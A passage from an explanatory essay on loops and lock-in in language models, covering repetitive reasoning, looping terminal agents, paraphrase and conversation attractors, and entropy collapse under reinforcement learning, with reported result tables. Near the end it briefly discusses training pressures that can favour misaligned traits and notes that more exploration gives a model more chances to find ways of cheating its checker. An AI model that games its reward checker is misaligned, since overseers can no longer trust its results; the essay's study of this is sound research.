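The second mechanism doesn't require a hard step. In another version of the maze, the training walks pick a branch at random, follow it to the end, and start again if the goal isn't there. A perfect student would give each branch a 20% probability. The model was slightly off, by perhaps five percentage points, and its errors persisted from one visit to the next. In 80% of cases, it ranked the same branch first as on its previous visit to the fork. The second-ranked branch also stayed the same 60% of the time, even though greedy choice never takes it, so the model wasn't only copying its last choice. Under greedy choice, the model entered its most-visited branch about 12 times per walk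 and found the goal in only 44% of walks.

Randomness solved the problem almost completely here. Accuracy rose to about 99% at the positive temperatures tested, and at T = 1 the walks were as short as the teacher's. Raising the temperature works well against small errors because several options have nearly equal scores and any of them will do. When the model hasn't learned which step is right, a higher temperature only makes it pick at random more often.

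Changing the training walks worked even better. When the walks slightly favoured branches that the walker hadn't tried yet, greedy choice reached the goal every time and never entered a branch twice. Favouring untried options made randomness unnecessary, as upper confidence bounds do in a bandit.

One example from a real model suggests that the first mechanism operates outside the maze too. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck on an AIME problem about pairing letters, repeating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. Pipis and colleagues cut its text off where the loop began and had both this student model and its teacher continue from there 50 times. At temperature 0.7, one of the student's continuations contained an idea that helps solve the problem, compared with 34 of the teacher's. At temperature 1, 8 of the student's did, compared with 32 of the teacher's. The extra randomness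 helped the student, but it still found a helpful idea far less often than the teacher, which had learned the problem better.

Repetition then makes either kind of loop harder to leave. In the maze, Pipis and colleagues replaced one training walk in a thousand with an endless loop. This hardly affected the model early in a walk, but once it started looping, its probability of jumping back rose towards 100%.

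### Loops of numbers and loops of sentences

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a test called LoopBench from tasks especially likely to cause loops. Its 700 problems include long division to hundreds of digits, the Tower of Hanoi, and puzzles about who is lying. They distinguished numerical loops, in which a model repeats the same digits, from statement loops, in which it repeats sentences. The table shows how often each kind occurred in five of the twelve open reasoning models they tested.

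| Model | Numerical, T = 0.1 | Numerical, T = 1 | Statement, T = 0.1 | Statement, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 31% | 15% | 61% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 32B | 21% | 11% | 45% | 2% |
| QwQ-32B | 38% | 18% | 8% | 2% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 45% | 21% | 18% | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 20% | 39% | 33% | 9% |

Statement loops became much rarer at the higher temperature in all twelve models. Numerical loops were more persistent, and in the two Phi-4 models they became about twice as common. Some of the improvement may come from a wider choice of tokens rather than from temperature itself, because the models could pick only from the five most likely tokens at T = 0.1 but from the top 30 at T = 1. All settings also included a mild penalty on repeated tokens.

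The numerical results may overstate the problem, because some correct answers repeat. One sample problem asks for the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The answer is exactly 9,999, so a model that follows the instructions must write 700 zeros. Duan and colleagues count any repeated run of more than 500 digits as a loop, so this correct answer would count as one, and changing the temperature should not prevent it.

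They report no clear link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. But in the distilled Qwen models, the only family in which both teams tested several sizes, the total rate at T = 0.1 fell from 92% at 7B to 76% at 14B and 67% at 32B. Larger models seem to loop less when their training is similar, while differences in training matter more across families.

Duan and colleagues also examined attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weight earlier tokens when it picks the next one. In the models they studied, most of the weight went to the very first tokens and the most recent ones. When the recent text is all repetition, the model therefore bases its next choice mainly on repetition, and the entropy of its next-token distribution drops to nearly zero. An ordinary temperature has little effect in this case, which is shown in the last column of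 the first table in this section.

That makes it worth catching a loop early, and there is some warning. Before a model repeats itself word for word, it often goes over the same ideas in different words, with many sentences that begin with "But" or "Wait". Duan and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recognise this state from the model's internal activity. It gives each sentence i a score x_i, which they add up as

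S_i = max(0, S_(i−1) + x_i − r)

where r is the average score in normal reasoning. An alarm goes off if the sum stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, so one odd sentence can't trigger it. Depending on the model, the method caught 64% to 76% of statement loops before they began, typically around 45 sentences ahead.

It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal answers, a serious weakness when loops are rare. If one answer in ten would loop, and a detector caught 76% of loops and wrongly flagged 28% of normal answers, about three quarters of its alarms would be false. Each alarm triggers an instruction to conclude and answer, so false alarms would cut short many sound chains of thought. The distilled 7B model finished its reasoning, though not necessarily with a correct answer, in 88% of looping cases when the instruction followed an early alarm, compared with 80% when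 it came after the loop had started.

### Agents that repeat a command

A model working as an agent can loop over actions as well as words. A terminal agent, which operates a computer by typing commands, may run the same failing command until its time runs out. In the undated *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, Duan, Shieh and colleagues (a different team from the LoopBench one) found that the entropy of an agent's actions starts to fall tens or even hundreds of turns before the agent loops. They used this fall as a warning and compared two responses, raising the temperature and replacing the agent's history with a summary.

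| Agent's model | Runs that loop, no intervention | Higher temperature | Summarised history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Raising the temperature prevented slightly more loops, but summarising better preserved the stronger model's success on its tasks. A summary removes the repeated commands from the text the model reads, which weakens the feedback without making each new command more random. The repair to the police urn worked in a similar way, by changing what went into the record instead of how the officer chose an area. With either method, at least three fifths of the loops remained.

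### Rewriting the same text again and again

Some loops form across a model's answers rather than within one, when the model keeps receiving its own earlier answers as input. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), models paraphrased a text, then paraphrased the paraphrase, and so on for 15 rounds. The models soon alternated between two versions, even though there are many ways to reword a sentence. GPT-4o-mini, for instance, went from "In this way, the filibuster serves as a safeguard" to "In this manner, the filibuster acts as a protection" and back.

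To measure this, Wang and colleagues compared each version T_i with the one two rounds earlier. With d as the share of the text that differs and M as the number of rounds, their score is

τ = 1 − average of d(T_i, T_(i−2)) for i from 3 to M

A perfect two-step cycle scores 1. On English sentences, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.83, and the least repetitive model, Llama 3 70B, scored 0.60. A single paraphrase typically changes the text by 0.68, so two unrelated rewordings should score far lower. The cycle has two steps because paraphrasing is reversible, meaning that the original text is also a good rewording of its paraphrase. Translating back and forth between two languages produced the same pattern.

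A higher temperature made successive versions differ more, but GPT-4o-mini kept alternating between two groups of similar texts. When Wang and colleagues raised the temperature further, the text turned into nonsense before the cycle broke. Neither switching at random among four prompts nor alternating among four models broke the cycle. Swapping words around in 5% of the text had more effect, lowering the score from 0.77 to 0.62. Replacing 5% of the words with synonyms lowered it only to 0.73.

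The cycle persisted partly because of the experiment's design. In each round the model wrote ten paraphrases, and by default only the most probable one went on to the next, which discarded much of the variety that sampling had created. Wang and colleagues recommend picking one of the ten at random instead, which weakened the cycle with little loss of meaning. Choosing randomly among whole paraphrases therefore helped more than adding randomness to each token, much as it did for the language models that played bandits.

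### Conversations that always end up in the same place

Two copies of a model that talk to each other with no task often drift towards a fixed theme or phrase. In one example from *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, both copies ended up repeating that grades are local and that a different gym has a different scale. Each model in the post reached roughly the same kind of ending from five different opening prompts. In the best-known case, Anthropic reported in 2025 that at least 90% of such conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and finally to near-wordless exchanges of symbols, an ending it called "spiritual bliss". In *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025), Scott Alexander attributes this to a slight bias towards spiritual topics, which is too small to notice in one reply but grows as each reply builds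 on the last.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics. When a model debated a copy of itself, its last replies had a style and content typical of that model. When they repeated some debates with three different random seeds, the last replies were similar across seeds. They didn't vary the temperature, but the result suggests that ordinary sampling noise affects the course of a conversation more than the style and content it ends with.

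These conversations resemble an urn whose function crosses the diagonal only once, where every run ends at the same point regardless of early luck. In Pólya's urn, by contrast, early luck decides the outcome. Random choice can keep early luck from deciding the result, but it has no obvious way to change an ending that luck didn't cause.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model talk without a topic for 200 rounds at temperatures from 0 to 2. They measured how far each conversation moved by turning each block of ten rounds into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computing its distance from the first block. They also measured the distance between separate runs.

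| Model and temperature | Distance from the start | Distance between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, T = 0 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| Phi-4, T = 2 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| GPT-4-mini, T = 0 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| GPT-4-mini, T = 2 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

Over the same range, the number of different words grew about 36-fold for Phi-4 and 21-fold for GPT-4-mini. Kong and colleagues conclude that more varied wording came with a narrower range of meaning, but the numbers at T = 2 are weak evidence for this. So many new words suggest that much of the text was gibberish, and different stretches of gibberish probably have similar embeddings. A conversation that is nonsense throughout would then score close to zero without having settled on any theme. The effect of temperature was also uneven between the two extremes. The safer conclusion is that none of the tested settings reliably widened the range of ideas.

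Twelve other kinds of intervention also failed to get the models out of the loop, including different prompts, removing the models' memory, and injecting random material every 30 rounds. Training a model to be more diverse made separate runs differ more, but only because each run repeated its own nonsense. Reddit discussions covered a wider range than the models did on the same topics, perhaps because people keep bringing in things from outside the conversation.

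Pairing a model with a different one can at least change where a conversation ends. When Ko and Geiping did this, GPT-4.1 nano moved on average two thirds of the way from its own usual ending towards its partner's, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved about a quarter of the way and drew its partners into commenting on the conversation itself. But in the longer runs by Kong and colleagues, conversations narrowed even in mixed groups.

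## Why does reinforcement learning use up a language model's randomness?

The loops inside an answer or a conversation end with the text, because the model's weights stay the same. Reinforcement learning changes the weights. The model writes some answers, training makes the better ones more likely, and the changed model writes the next batch, so whatever the model favours shapes the data it learns from next. In most such runs, the entropy of the model's output, a measure of its randomness, drops quickly towards zero. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

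Some loss of entropy results from learning. Once a model has learned that 7 × 8 is 56, sampling 54 now and then has no benefit. But the loss often also removes correct approaches that were less common, and some of its causes have nothing to do with which answers are correct.

### Learning from checked answers

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems with a known result or coding tasks with tests. A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. One round works as follows:

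1. The model writes several answers to the same problem, say eight, drawing each token at random from its softmax.
2. A program checks the answers and gives each a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. Each answer gets an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.
4. The training step raises the probability of the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those in answers with a negative one.

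If two of the eight answers are correct, the average reward is 0.25. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, including tokens that did not affect the result.

This method can't work without randomness. At temperature zero all eight answers would be the same, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. The advantages are also zero when the answers differ but are all correct or all wrong. A model that solves a problem 95% of the time gets eight correct answers in 66% of groups, so it learns less and less from problems it has nearly mastered.

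In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly models lose randomness during training. They trained eleven open models from four families with three algorithms, including GRPO, without trying to preserve entropy. According to a June 2025 summary of the paper, entropy had fallen by 73% after 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, and the models had already made 76% of their eventual gains in test scores. The relationship between entropy and score was regular enough that the researchers could fit a curve to it.

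### When a reward lowers entropy

A short calculation shows why entropy falls. Consider the choice of a single token, where token i has probability p_i and advantage A_i. The easiest update to analyse is the natural policy gradient, which adds ηA_i to each token's logit. Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the size of the step. The new probability is then proportional to p_i × exp(ηA_i), and for small η it differs from the old one by

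Δp_i ≈ η p_i (A_i − Ā)

where Ā is the average advantage, p_1 A_1 + p_2 A_2 + ... Small changes in the probabilities change the entropy H, here with natural logarithms instead of bits, by −(Δp_1 ln p_1 + Δp_2 ln p_2 + ...), because the other terms add up to the total change in probability, which is zero. Putting in the formula for Δp_i gives

ΔH ≈ −η [p_1 (A_1 − Ā) ln p_1 + p_2 (A_2 − Ā) ln p_2 + ...] = −η Cov(ln p, A)

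The covariance is positive when the more likely tokens tend to have the higher advantages. In that case entropy falls.

Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, which gives an entropy of 0.613. Only one token is correct, and the advantage is simply the reward minus its average. If the first token is correct, its advantage is 0.2 and that of the others is −0.8, so the covariance is

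0.80 × 0.2 × (−0.223) + 0.15 × (−0.8) × (−1.897) + 0.05 × (−0.8) × (−2.996) = +0.31

The table compares this with the other two cases, for one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

| Correct token | Covariance | Entropy after the step |
|---|---|---|
| First (80%) | +0.31 | 0.582 |
| Second (15%) | −0.19 | 0.632 |
| Third (5%) | −0.12 | 0.625 |

Training lowers entropy when it rewards a likely token or penalises an unlikely one, and raises entropy when it rewards an unlikely token or penalises a likely one.

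The three covariances add up to zero, so entropy would stay the same on average if each token were correct equally often. But a trained language model's most probable token is usually correct more often than the others. If each token is correct exactly as often as its probability suggests, the average covariance is +0.21. It is positive for any model calibrated this way, unless all the tokens are equally likely. Even an overconfident model loses entropy in this example if its most probable token is correct more than a third of the time and the other two split the remaining cases equally.

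A language model's randomness collapses during reinforcement learning because training mostly rewards the model for what it already tends to say. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance between an output's probability and its advantage (how much better than average it scored) stayed mostly positive throughout training and matched the measured changes in entropy.

A surprising success raises entropy only temporarily. If the third token keeps being correct, entropy rises from 0.61 to a peak of 0.93, when that token's probability reaches 39%. After that, the token is no longer surprising, and each further success lowers entropy. Learning alone could keep a model's entropy up only if new surprising successes kept occurring.

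### Tokens that share weights

The calculation above treats each token's logit as something the training step can set separately. In a real model all tokens depend on the same weights, so raising one also moves others. Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, proved a more general rule for an ordinary gradient step:

ΔH ≈ −α × average over a and a′ of [A(a) × L(a′) × u(a)·u(a′)]

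Here a and a′ are two tokens drawn independently from the policy, α is the learning rate, and L(a′) is the log-probability of a′ minus the average log-probability. The vector u(a) is the direction the weights must move to raise the log-probability of a. The product u(a)·u(a′) is large when a step that makes a more likely also makes a′ more likely. For example, rewarding "therefore" may also make "so" more likely, which lowers entropy further if "so" was already likely and raises it if "so" was rare.

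If different tokens didn't affect each other, only the pairs in which a and a′ are the same token would count. The rule would then reduce to

ΔH ∝ −average over a of [A(a) × L(a) × p(a)]

This is close to the covariance rule, but it weights each token by its probability one extra time. With the three tokens above, the bracket averages +0.078 if the first token is correct and −0.017 if the third is. The signs are the same as before, but a rare success now does even less to offset a common one.

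The extra factor also creates a self-reinforcing loop among correct answers. Suppose a model writes one correct solution 40% of the time, a different correct solution 10% of the time, and wrong answers otherwise. The natural gradient raises the logits of both solutions equally, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 4 to 1. If each solution has its own logit, an ordinary gradient step raises the first one's logit four times as much, because the model writes it four times as often. The common solution's lead therefore grows, although both earn the same reward. Even if the update treated them equally, chance could still eliminate one of them. Real training uses shared weights and more complicated optimizers, so the effect will be less tidy. But it fits what Petrenko and colleagues describe as the usual form of collapse, in which training narrows the model around solutions that were already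 likely and neglects other correct ones.

### Using the same answers more than once

Generating answers takes a lot of computing time, so GRPO uses each batch for several updates, and its advantages go out of date after the first. Suppose a quarter of the answers to a problem were correct, which gives each correct answer an advantage of 0.75 before division by the standard deviation. If the first update raises the success rate to 40%, a correct answer in a fresh batch would have an advantage of only 0.6, but the second update still uses 0.75.

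Petrenko and colleagues compared GRPO with RLOO, an algorithm that makes one update with each batch and then has the model write new answers. They trained two of Alibaba's Qwen-3 models on competition maths and on AppWorld, a test in which an agent completes tasks in simulated apps. GRPO went through every batch twice, in smaller portions, and lost nearly 90% of its entropy over training, considerably more than RLOO.

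Unlike GRPO, RLOO also doesn't divide the advantage by the standard deviation. This probably doesn't matter, because a third algorithm called LOOP, which reuses answers as GRPO does but skips the division, behaved almost exactly like GRPO. A remaining difference is that GRPO and LOOP limit their updates by clipping, while RLOO doesn't. Even with RLOO's fresh answers, if the model starts out well calibrated to the task, likely tokens still earn higher advantages and entropy still falls, only more slowly.

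### Why clipping is not neutral

Repeated updates on the same answers could change a policy too much, so GRPO limits them. It divides each token's new probability by the probability the token had when the model wrote the answer. With the usual limit of 20%, GRPO stops pushing up the probability of a token with a positive advantage once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and stops pushing down the probability of a token with a negative advantage once the ratio drops below 0.8.

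Such limits do slow the collapse. Petrenko and colleagues prove that they keep entropy from falling by more than 20% between one batch of answers and the next, but ten batches at that rate would still remove 89% of it.

The limit also affects rare and common tokens differently. A token at 1% reaches the upper limit after gaining a fifth of a percentage point, while a token at 90% can never reach it because its probability would have to exceed 100%. Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) worked out the consequences in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, which calls the upper limit "clip-high" and the lower limit "clip-low".

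Clipping cancels part of an update, so its effect on entropy is the opposite of what the cancelled part would have done. When an unlikely token earns a reward, raising its probability would increase entropy, and clip-high prevents some of that increase. When an unlikely token earns a penalty, lowering its probability would reduce entropy, and clip-low prevents some of that reduction. For likely tokens both effects would be reversed. In the natural-gradient version of the theorem, the size of each effect depends on how often clipping happens, on the advantage, and on the quantity

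−ln p − H

which is how surprising the clipped token is compared with the average token. Clip-high lowers entropy and clip-low raises it if this quantity is mostly positive, meaning that the clipped tokens are mostly rare ones.

Clipping mostly affects rare tokens because a language model gives one token nearly all the probability at most positions. Suppose the top token has a probability of 99% and one update lowers it to 98.5%. The ratio of its new probability to its old one is 0.995, far from either limit. The remaining tokens go from 1% to 1.5% in total, so their ratio is about 1.5, which is above the upper limit, and the next update on the same answers can't raise any of them further. When Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on school maths problems, one token had at least 99% of the probability in 63% of positions at the start and in 86% after 360 steps. Collapse therefore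 makes the positions where clipping can have this effect more common. When they instead trained a model with freshly initialised weights, which spreads its probability almost evenly, clipping had no consistent effect and entropy stayed roughly constant.

### Training on random rewards

Random rewards make the effect of clipping easy to isolate. If a coin flip decides which answers get a reward, likely and unlikely tokens have the same advantage on average, so the covariance is zero and the reward itself should leave entropy unchanged. Any steady change in entropy must come from another part of the algorithm, such as clipping.

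Park and colleagues found that entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models when both clipping limits were at the usual 20%, because clip-high had a stronger effect than clip-low. Tightening the upper limit made entropy fall faster, and tightening the lower one made it rise.

They also ran a more direct test with the true rewards and a standard optimizer. They gave Qwen2.5-3B one update, copied the updated model, and gave each copy the same second update except for the clipping. Clip-high lowered entropy by about 0.0015 in that step, while clip-low raised it by about 0.0006. Each had much the same effect whether or not the other was used. This is good evidence that the theory, which assumes separate logits for every token, also holds for real networks.

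With true rewards, however, clipping is only part of the cause. Switching off clip-high made entropy rise when the rewards were random, but entropy still fell when they were true.

These results bear on an odd 2025 finding by Shao and colleagues that training on random rewards clearly improved the maths scores of Qwen models but did little or nothing for Llama and Olmo. Park and colleagues suggest that such training works mainly by reducing entropy. Petrenko and colleagues take a similar view, and point to other studies in which models improved when rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answer or for being more certain. If a model's most likely answer is usually correct, making that answer more likely raises the score without teaching the model anything new.

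Lower entropy can't be the whole explanation, though, because entropy also fell in Llama and Olmo. The approaches a model narrows down to must matter as well. The approaches Qwen used most often on these problems may have been better than its average answer, in which case almost any training that favoured them would have looked like progress.

### Rounding errors

Developers usually train language models with 16-bit numbers to save memory. The most common format, bfloat16, is accurate to two to three significant digits. A token with a probability of 0.1% has a log-probability of −6.9, and bfloat16 can store numbers near that value only in steps of 1/32. Many training programs calculate the ratio for clipping from two log-probabilities rounded this way, so the ratio can be off by about 3%.

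These errors don't quite cancel out, because the program exponentiates the difference between the two log-probabilities, which makes upward errors slightly larger than downward ones. Petrenko and colleagues prove that the resulting ratio is too high on average. Tokens with a positive advantage therefore reach the upper limit too early, while those with a negative advantage reach the lower limit too late, and both effects reduce entropy.

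By a rough calculation, the average error for the token above is only about a hundredth of a percent, so the proof alone doesn't explain a large effect. But Petrenko and colleagues did find a large effect when they calculated the ratio at full precision and switched the training to float16, another 16-bit format, which stores numbers in finer steps. They tried this with DAPO, a relative of GRPO that allows increases of up to 28% but decreases of only 20%, which should protect entropy. On AppWorld, DAPO's entropy had collapsed before the change but rose quickly after it.

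That run combined two changes, so it doesn't show how much of the effect came from the bias in clipping. Float16 also fixes a separate problem. Developers typically use one program to generate answers and another to train the model, and the probabilities the two programs calculate for each token differ more with bfloat16. An engineer who sees entropy collapse should check the numerical precision before assuming the reward is the cause. Petrenko and colleagues suspect that numerical precision, not the algorithms, caused some of the collapses in earlier research.

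### A behaviour has to come up before training can reinforce it

The same mathematics applies to whole behaviours, such as checking one's work or guessing what the grader wants. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. Earlier discussion of these pressures was mostly qualitative. Apollo mainly wants to find out which pressures favour misaligned traits, so that developers can remove the cause.

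Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, separately derived a formula that makes the role of sampling clear. Give every answer a score s for how strongly it shows a trait, and let ω be the answer's new probability divided by its old one. The average level T of the trait then changes by

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

as long as an answer's score doesn't depend on which version of the model wrote it. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how natural selection changes the average of a trait. The covariance rule for entropy is a special case, to first order, in which the score is how surprising the answer is.

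For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, a natural-gradient step on whole answers turns this into

Δq ≈ η q (1 − q) d

where q is the share of answers with the trait, and d is how much higher their average advantage is than that of the rest. A trait that half the answers show spreads about 25 times as fast as an equally useful one that 1% of them show. At q = 0 nothing changes, however useful the trait would be. Nothing changes at q = 1 either, since there are no answers without the trait for comparison. Soubki and colleagues confirmed the first point in a small simulation with 16 possible answers to each of 512 problems. The reward depended only on an answer's quality, but traits that went along with quality became more common and traits that went along with poor answers became rarer. A trait that none of the possible answers had could do neither.

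A softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so q is never exactly zero in a language model. But training uses only the answers the model writes. With 512 answers per step, a behaviour that appears in one answer in a million comes up about once in 2,000 steps. Until it appears, it can't be rewarded directly, though rewards for similar behaviours could still make it more common because tokens share weights.

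Entropy collapse makes this problem much worse than one might expect from the fall in entropy per token. Suppose a new strategy requires five separate choices, each with a probability of 5%. The model will use it about once in 3 million answers. If training halves each probability, that becomes once in 100 million. If a higher temperature instead doubles the original probabilities, the model will use the strategy once in 100,000 answers, about 1,000 times as often as after the collapse. The randomness has to be present early, before the probabilities of the unusual steps have shrunk.

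Soubki and colleagues also ran an experiment in which a model became stuck on a poor strategy. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic and added a hint to each question, such as "Another person suggested D." The share of correct hints ranged from 10% to 90% across runs, and the reward depended only on whether the answer was correct. To measure how much the model relied on hints, they gave it wrong ones and counted how often it changed its answer to match them.

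| Share of hints that were correct in training | Runs that ended up following almost every wrong hint |
|---|---|
| 10% or 25% | 0 of 3 each |
| 50% | 1 of 3 |
| 75% | 2 of 3 |
| 90% | 2 of 3 |

A model that copies every hint is correct only as often as the hints are. When Soubki and colleagues trained the same model without hints, it learned to answer 99% of the questions correctly. So copying was the worse strategy even when 90% of hints were correct, and much worse at 50%. It probably brought more reward early in training, while the model still made many arithmetic mistakes. Once nearly all of the model's answers followed the hint, training had few independent answers left to reward. The greedy bandit learner from earlier gets stuck on the worse arm in much the same way. Three runs per setting are too few to estimate how often this happens, but they show that runs with the same reward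 can end differently.

The formula accounted for these changes well, with an average error of less than 0.016 at the end of training. But it doesn't predict them in advance, because calculating ω requires the model from both before and after the update.

*Physics of RL*, an online essay, uses a toy model to predict when a model will learn to think about how to get a high reward, instead of learning separate skills for each task. A habit that helps on many tasks is reinforced by all of them, so as training becomes more varied, the habit can start out rarer and still take over. In the simulations, the number of different tasks needed for the habit to take over grew as its initial probability shrank, following nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. But the toy model follows average rates of change, so even the rarest habit is reinforced slightly at every moment. In real training, a habit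 that is rare enough would not appear at all for long stretches, so the toy model probably overstates how easily it could take over.

This limit applies to harmful behaviours as well as useful ones. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward evaluates. A developer who adds randomness to help a model find better solutions to maths problems also gives it more chances to find ways of cheating the checker, and training reinforces whichever earns a reward.

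## Can sampling noise itself cause lock-in?

Reinforcement learning narrows a model's answers partly because it mostly rewards already likely answers. But the answers could narrow even if training treated every correct one equally, because a model learns from a limited number of samples, and by chance some answers come up more often than their probability suggests. In the recommender simulation, noise sped up a loop by helping the recommender find the most habit-forming items. Sampling noise can also start a loop among equally good options.

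### Drift

Geneticists call this process drift. Their standard description, the Wright–Fisher model, dates from around 1930. In each round, N random draws from the current shares set the shares for the next round. If 10 of 16 draws are option A, A's share becomes 10/16, and the next 16 draws use that share.

To measure diversity, let D be the chance that two random picks from the current shares show different options:

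D = 1 − (p_1² + p_2² + ...)

Now make two picks from the next round's shares. With probability 1/N, both land on the same one of the N draws, so they match. Otherwise they land on two separate draws, which differ with probability D. The expected diversity after one round is therefore

(1 − 1/N) × D

With N = 16, about 4% of the diversity remains after 50 rounds, even though no option is better than any other. Eventually one option reaches a share of 100%. An option's average share doesn't change from round to round, so its chance of taking over equals its current share. An option with a 10% share takes over in a tenth of runs and disappears in the rest.

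Pólya's urn also samples at random from its own past, but it keeps all its old balls, so each draw matters less than the one before. Its expected diversity falls by only a third in total. The Wright–Fisher model discards its old record every round, so the noise never gets smaller.

Reinforcement learning is in between, because each training step moves a model's probabilities only part of the way towards its latest samples. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar, 2026) gives a formula for the noise in such partial updates. It implies that if the probabilities move a fraction η of the way, expected diversity is multiplied by 1 − η²/N each round.

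| Draws per round (N) | Step (η) | Diversity left after 50 rounds | Rounds until half is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 4% | 11 |
| 64 | 1 | 46% | 44 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 97% | 1,100 |
| 64 | 0.1 | 99% | 4,400 |

Making each step a tenth as large slows drift a hundredfold. But the model also learns ten times more slowly, so by the time it has learned the same amount, it has drifted about a tenth as much. Sampling ten times as many answers per step would also reduce drift about tenfold.

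### Equal rewards for all correct answers

Drift matters for RLVR because the reward does not oppose it. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) prove in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* that every distribution over correct answers is equally optimal, because the objective is the total probability of a correct answer. If a problem has three correct solutions, a model that writes each of them a third of the time scores 1, and so does a model that always writes the first. Once every answer in a group is correct, GRPO leaves each solution's share unchanged.

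Lochab and her coauthors tested what happens before that point. They trained a small softmax policy with GRPO to choose among 20 outputs, three of them correct, and ran it five times from each of three starting points. When the correct outputs started out equally likely, a single one came to dominate each run. It was the first output in three runs, the second in one and the third in one. When the starting odds were 1.5 to 1.2 to 1, the output that started out most likely came to dominate all five runs.

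Luck therefore decided the winner only when the start was even. After that a feedback loop took over. For two correct solutions with probabilities p_1 and p_2, Lochab and colleagues calculate that one update changes the logarithm of p_1/p_2 by an average of

η × A × K × (p_1 − p_2)

where A is the advantage that correct answers share and K is the number of answers in the group. The average change is zero when the two are tied, but any lead tends to grow.

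Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar find instead that GRPO on average preserves the ratio between two correct solutions, so only drift can eliminate one. Their result differs because they assume a natural gradient update, which has the same effect on both solutions. The ordinary gradient step on separate logits, described in the previous section, favours the more common one. In their simulation with eight correct answers and four wrong ones, GRPO typically took about 4,700 steps to settle on one solution with 16 samples per step. With 64 samples, it had not settled after 5,000 steps.

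They also analyse two other training methods. One of them, STaR, has a model write answers and trains it on the correct ones. In their equations, the logarithm of p_a/p_b grows at the rate (p_a − p_b)/ρ, where ρ is the total probability of a correct answer, so whichever answer is more probable early on comes to dominate. In the simulation, STaR collapsed almost immediately. However, this seems to depend on how the model is updated. A model trained until it exactly reproduced the mix of accepted answers would follow the Wright–Fisher model again, so it would only drift.

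Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer. It reinforces a correct answer less as that answer becomes more likely, so rarer correct answers catch up. This protects variety better, but it evens out the probabilities of individual answers rather than methods. If one method has nine possible wordings and another has one, making all ten equally likely gives the first method 90% of the probability. Sampling noise can also upset the balance and let a few answers dominate.

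### How much drift is there in real training?

In their main experiments, Lochab and colleagues trained language models on 10,000 maths problems, going through the set twice with 64 problems per step and eight answers to each, for a total of about 312 steps. In the extreme case where every step replaced the old shares completely, two solutions that compete on a single problem would be sampled together in only two steps, with eight draws each time, and would keep 77% of their diversity. Two methods that compete on every problem would have 512 draws in each of the 312 steps and would keep 54%.

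Methods that compete on about one problem per step are much more vulnerable to drift, because they get only eight draws per step over 312 steps. Practically none of their diversity would survive under full replacement, but about 68% would with steps a tenth as large. Drift alone is probably too weak to explain most of the narrowing in a run of this length, though it could remove some specialised techniques. Its larger effect may be to create small leads that the feedback loop then enlarges.

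Lochab and colleagues' remedy, UCPO, leaves the total advantage of the correct answers in a group unchanged but gives more of it to the less likely ones. They measured pass@1, the chance that a single answer is correct, and pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 is. The table shows averages over five maths tests.

| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
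| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 1.5B | 41.8% | 39.7% | 74.8% | 78.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled into Qwen, 7B | 47.4% | 47.6% | 79.7% | 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% | 33.9% | 68.4% | 73.2% |

All three models solved more problems within 64 attempts when trained with UCPO than with ordinary GRPO, and only the smallest became noticeably less accurate on single answers. GRPO had apparently been discarding approaches that would have solved some of the harder problems.

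### When accuracy collapses too

Losing variety could eventually reduce a model's accuracy as well. Huang, Xu and Li (2026), in *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, describe training runs in which accuracy rises for a long time and then suddenly drops. They saw this in Qwen and Phi models, with GRPO, DAPO and other algorithms, and attribute the drop to the model losing all but one strategy.

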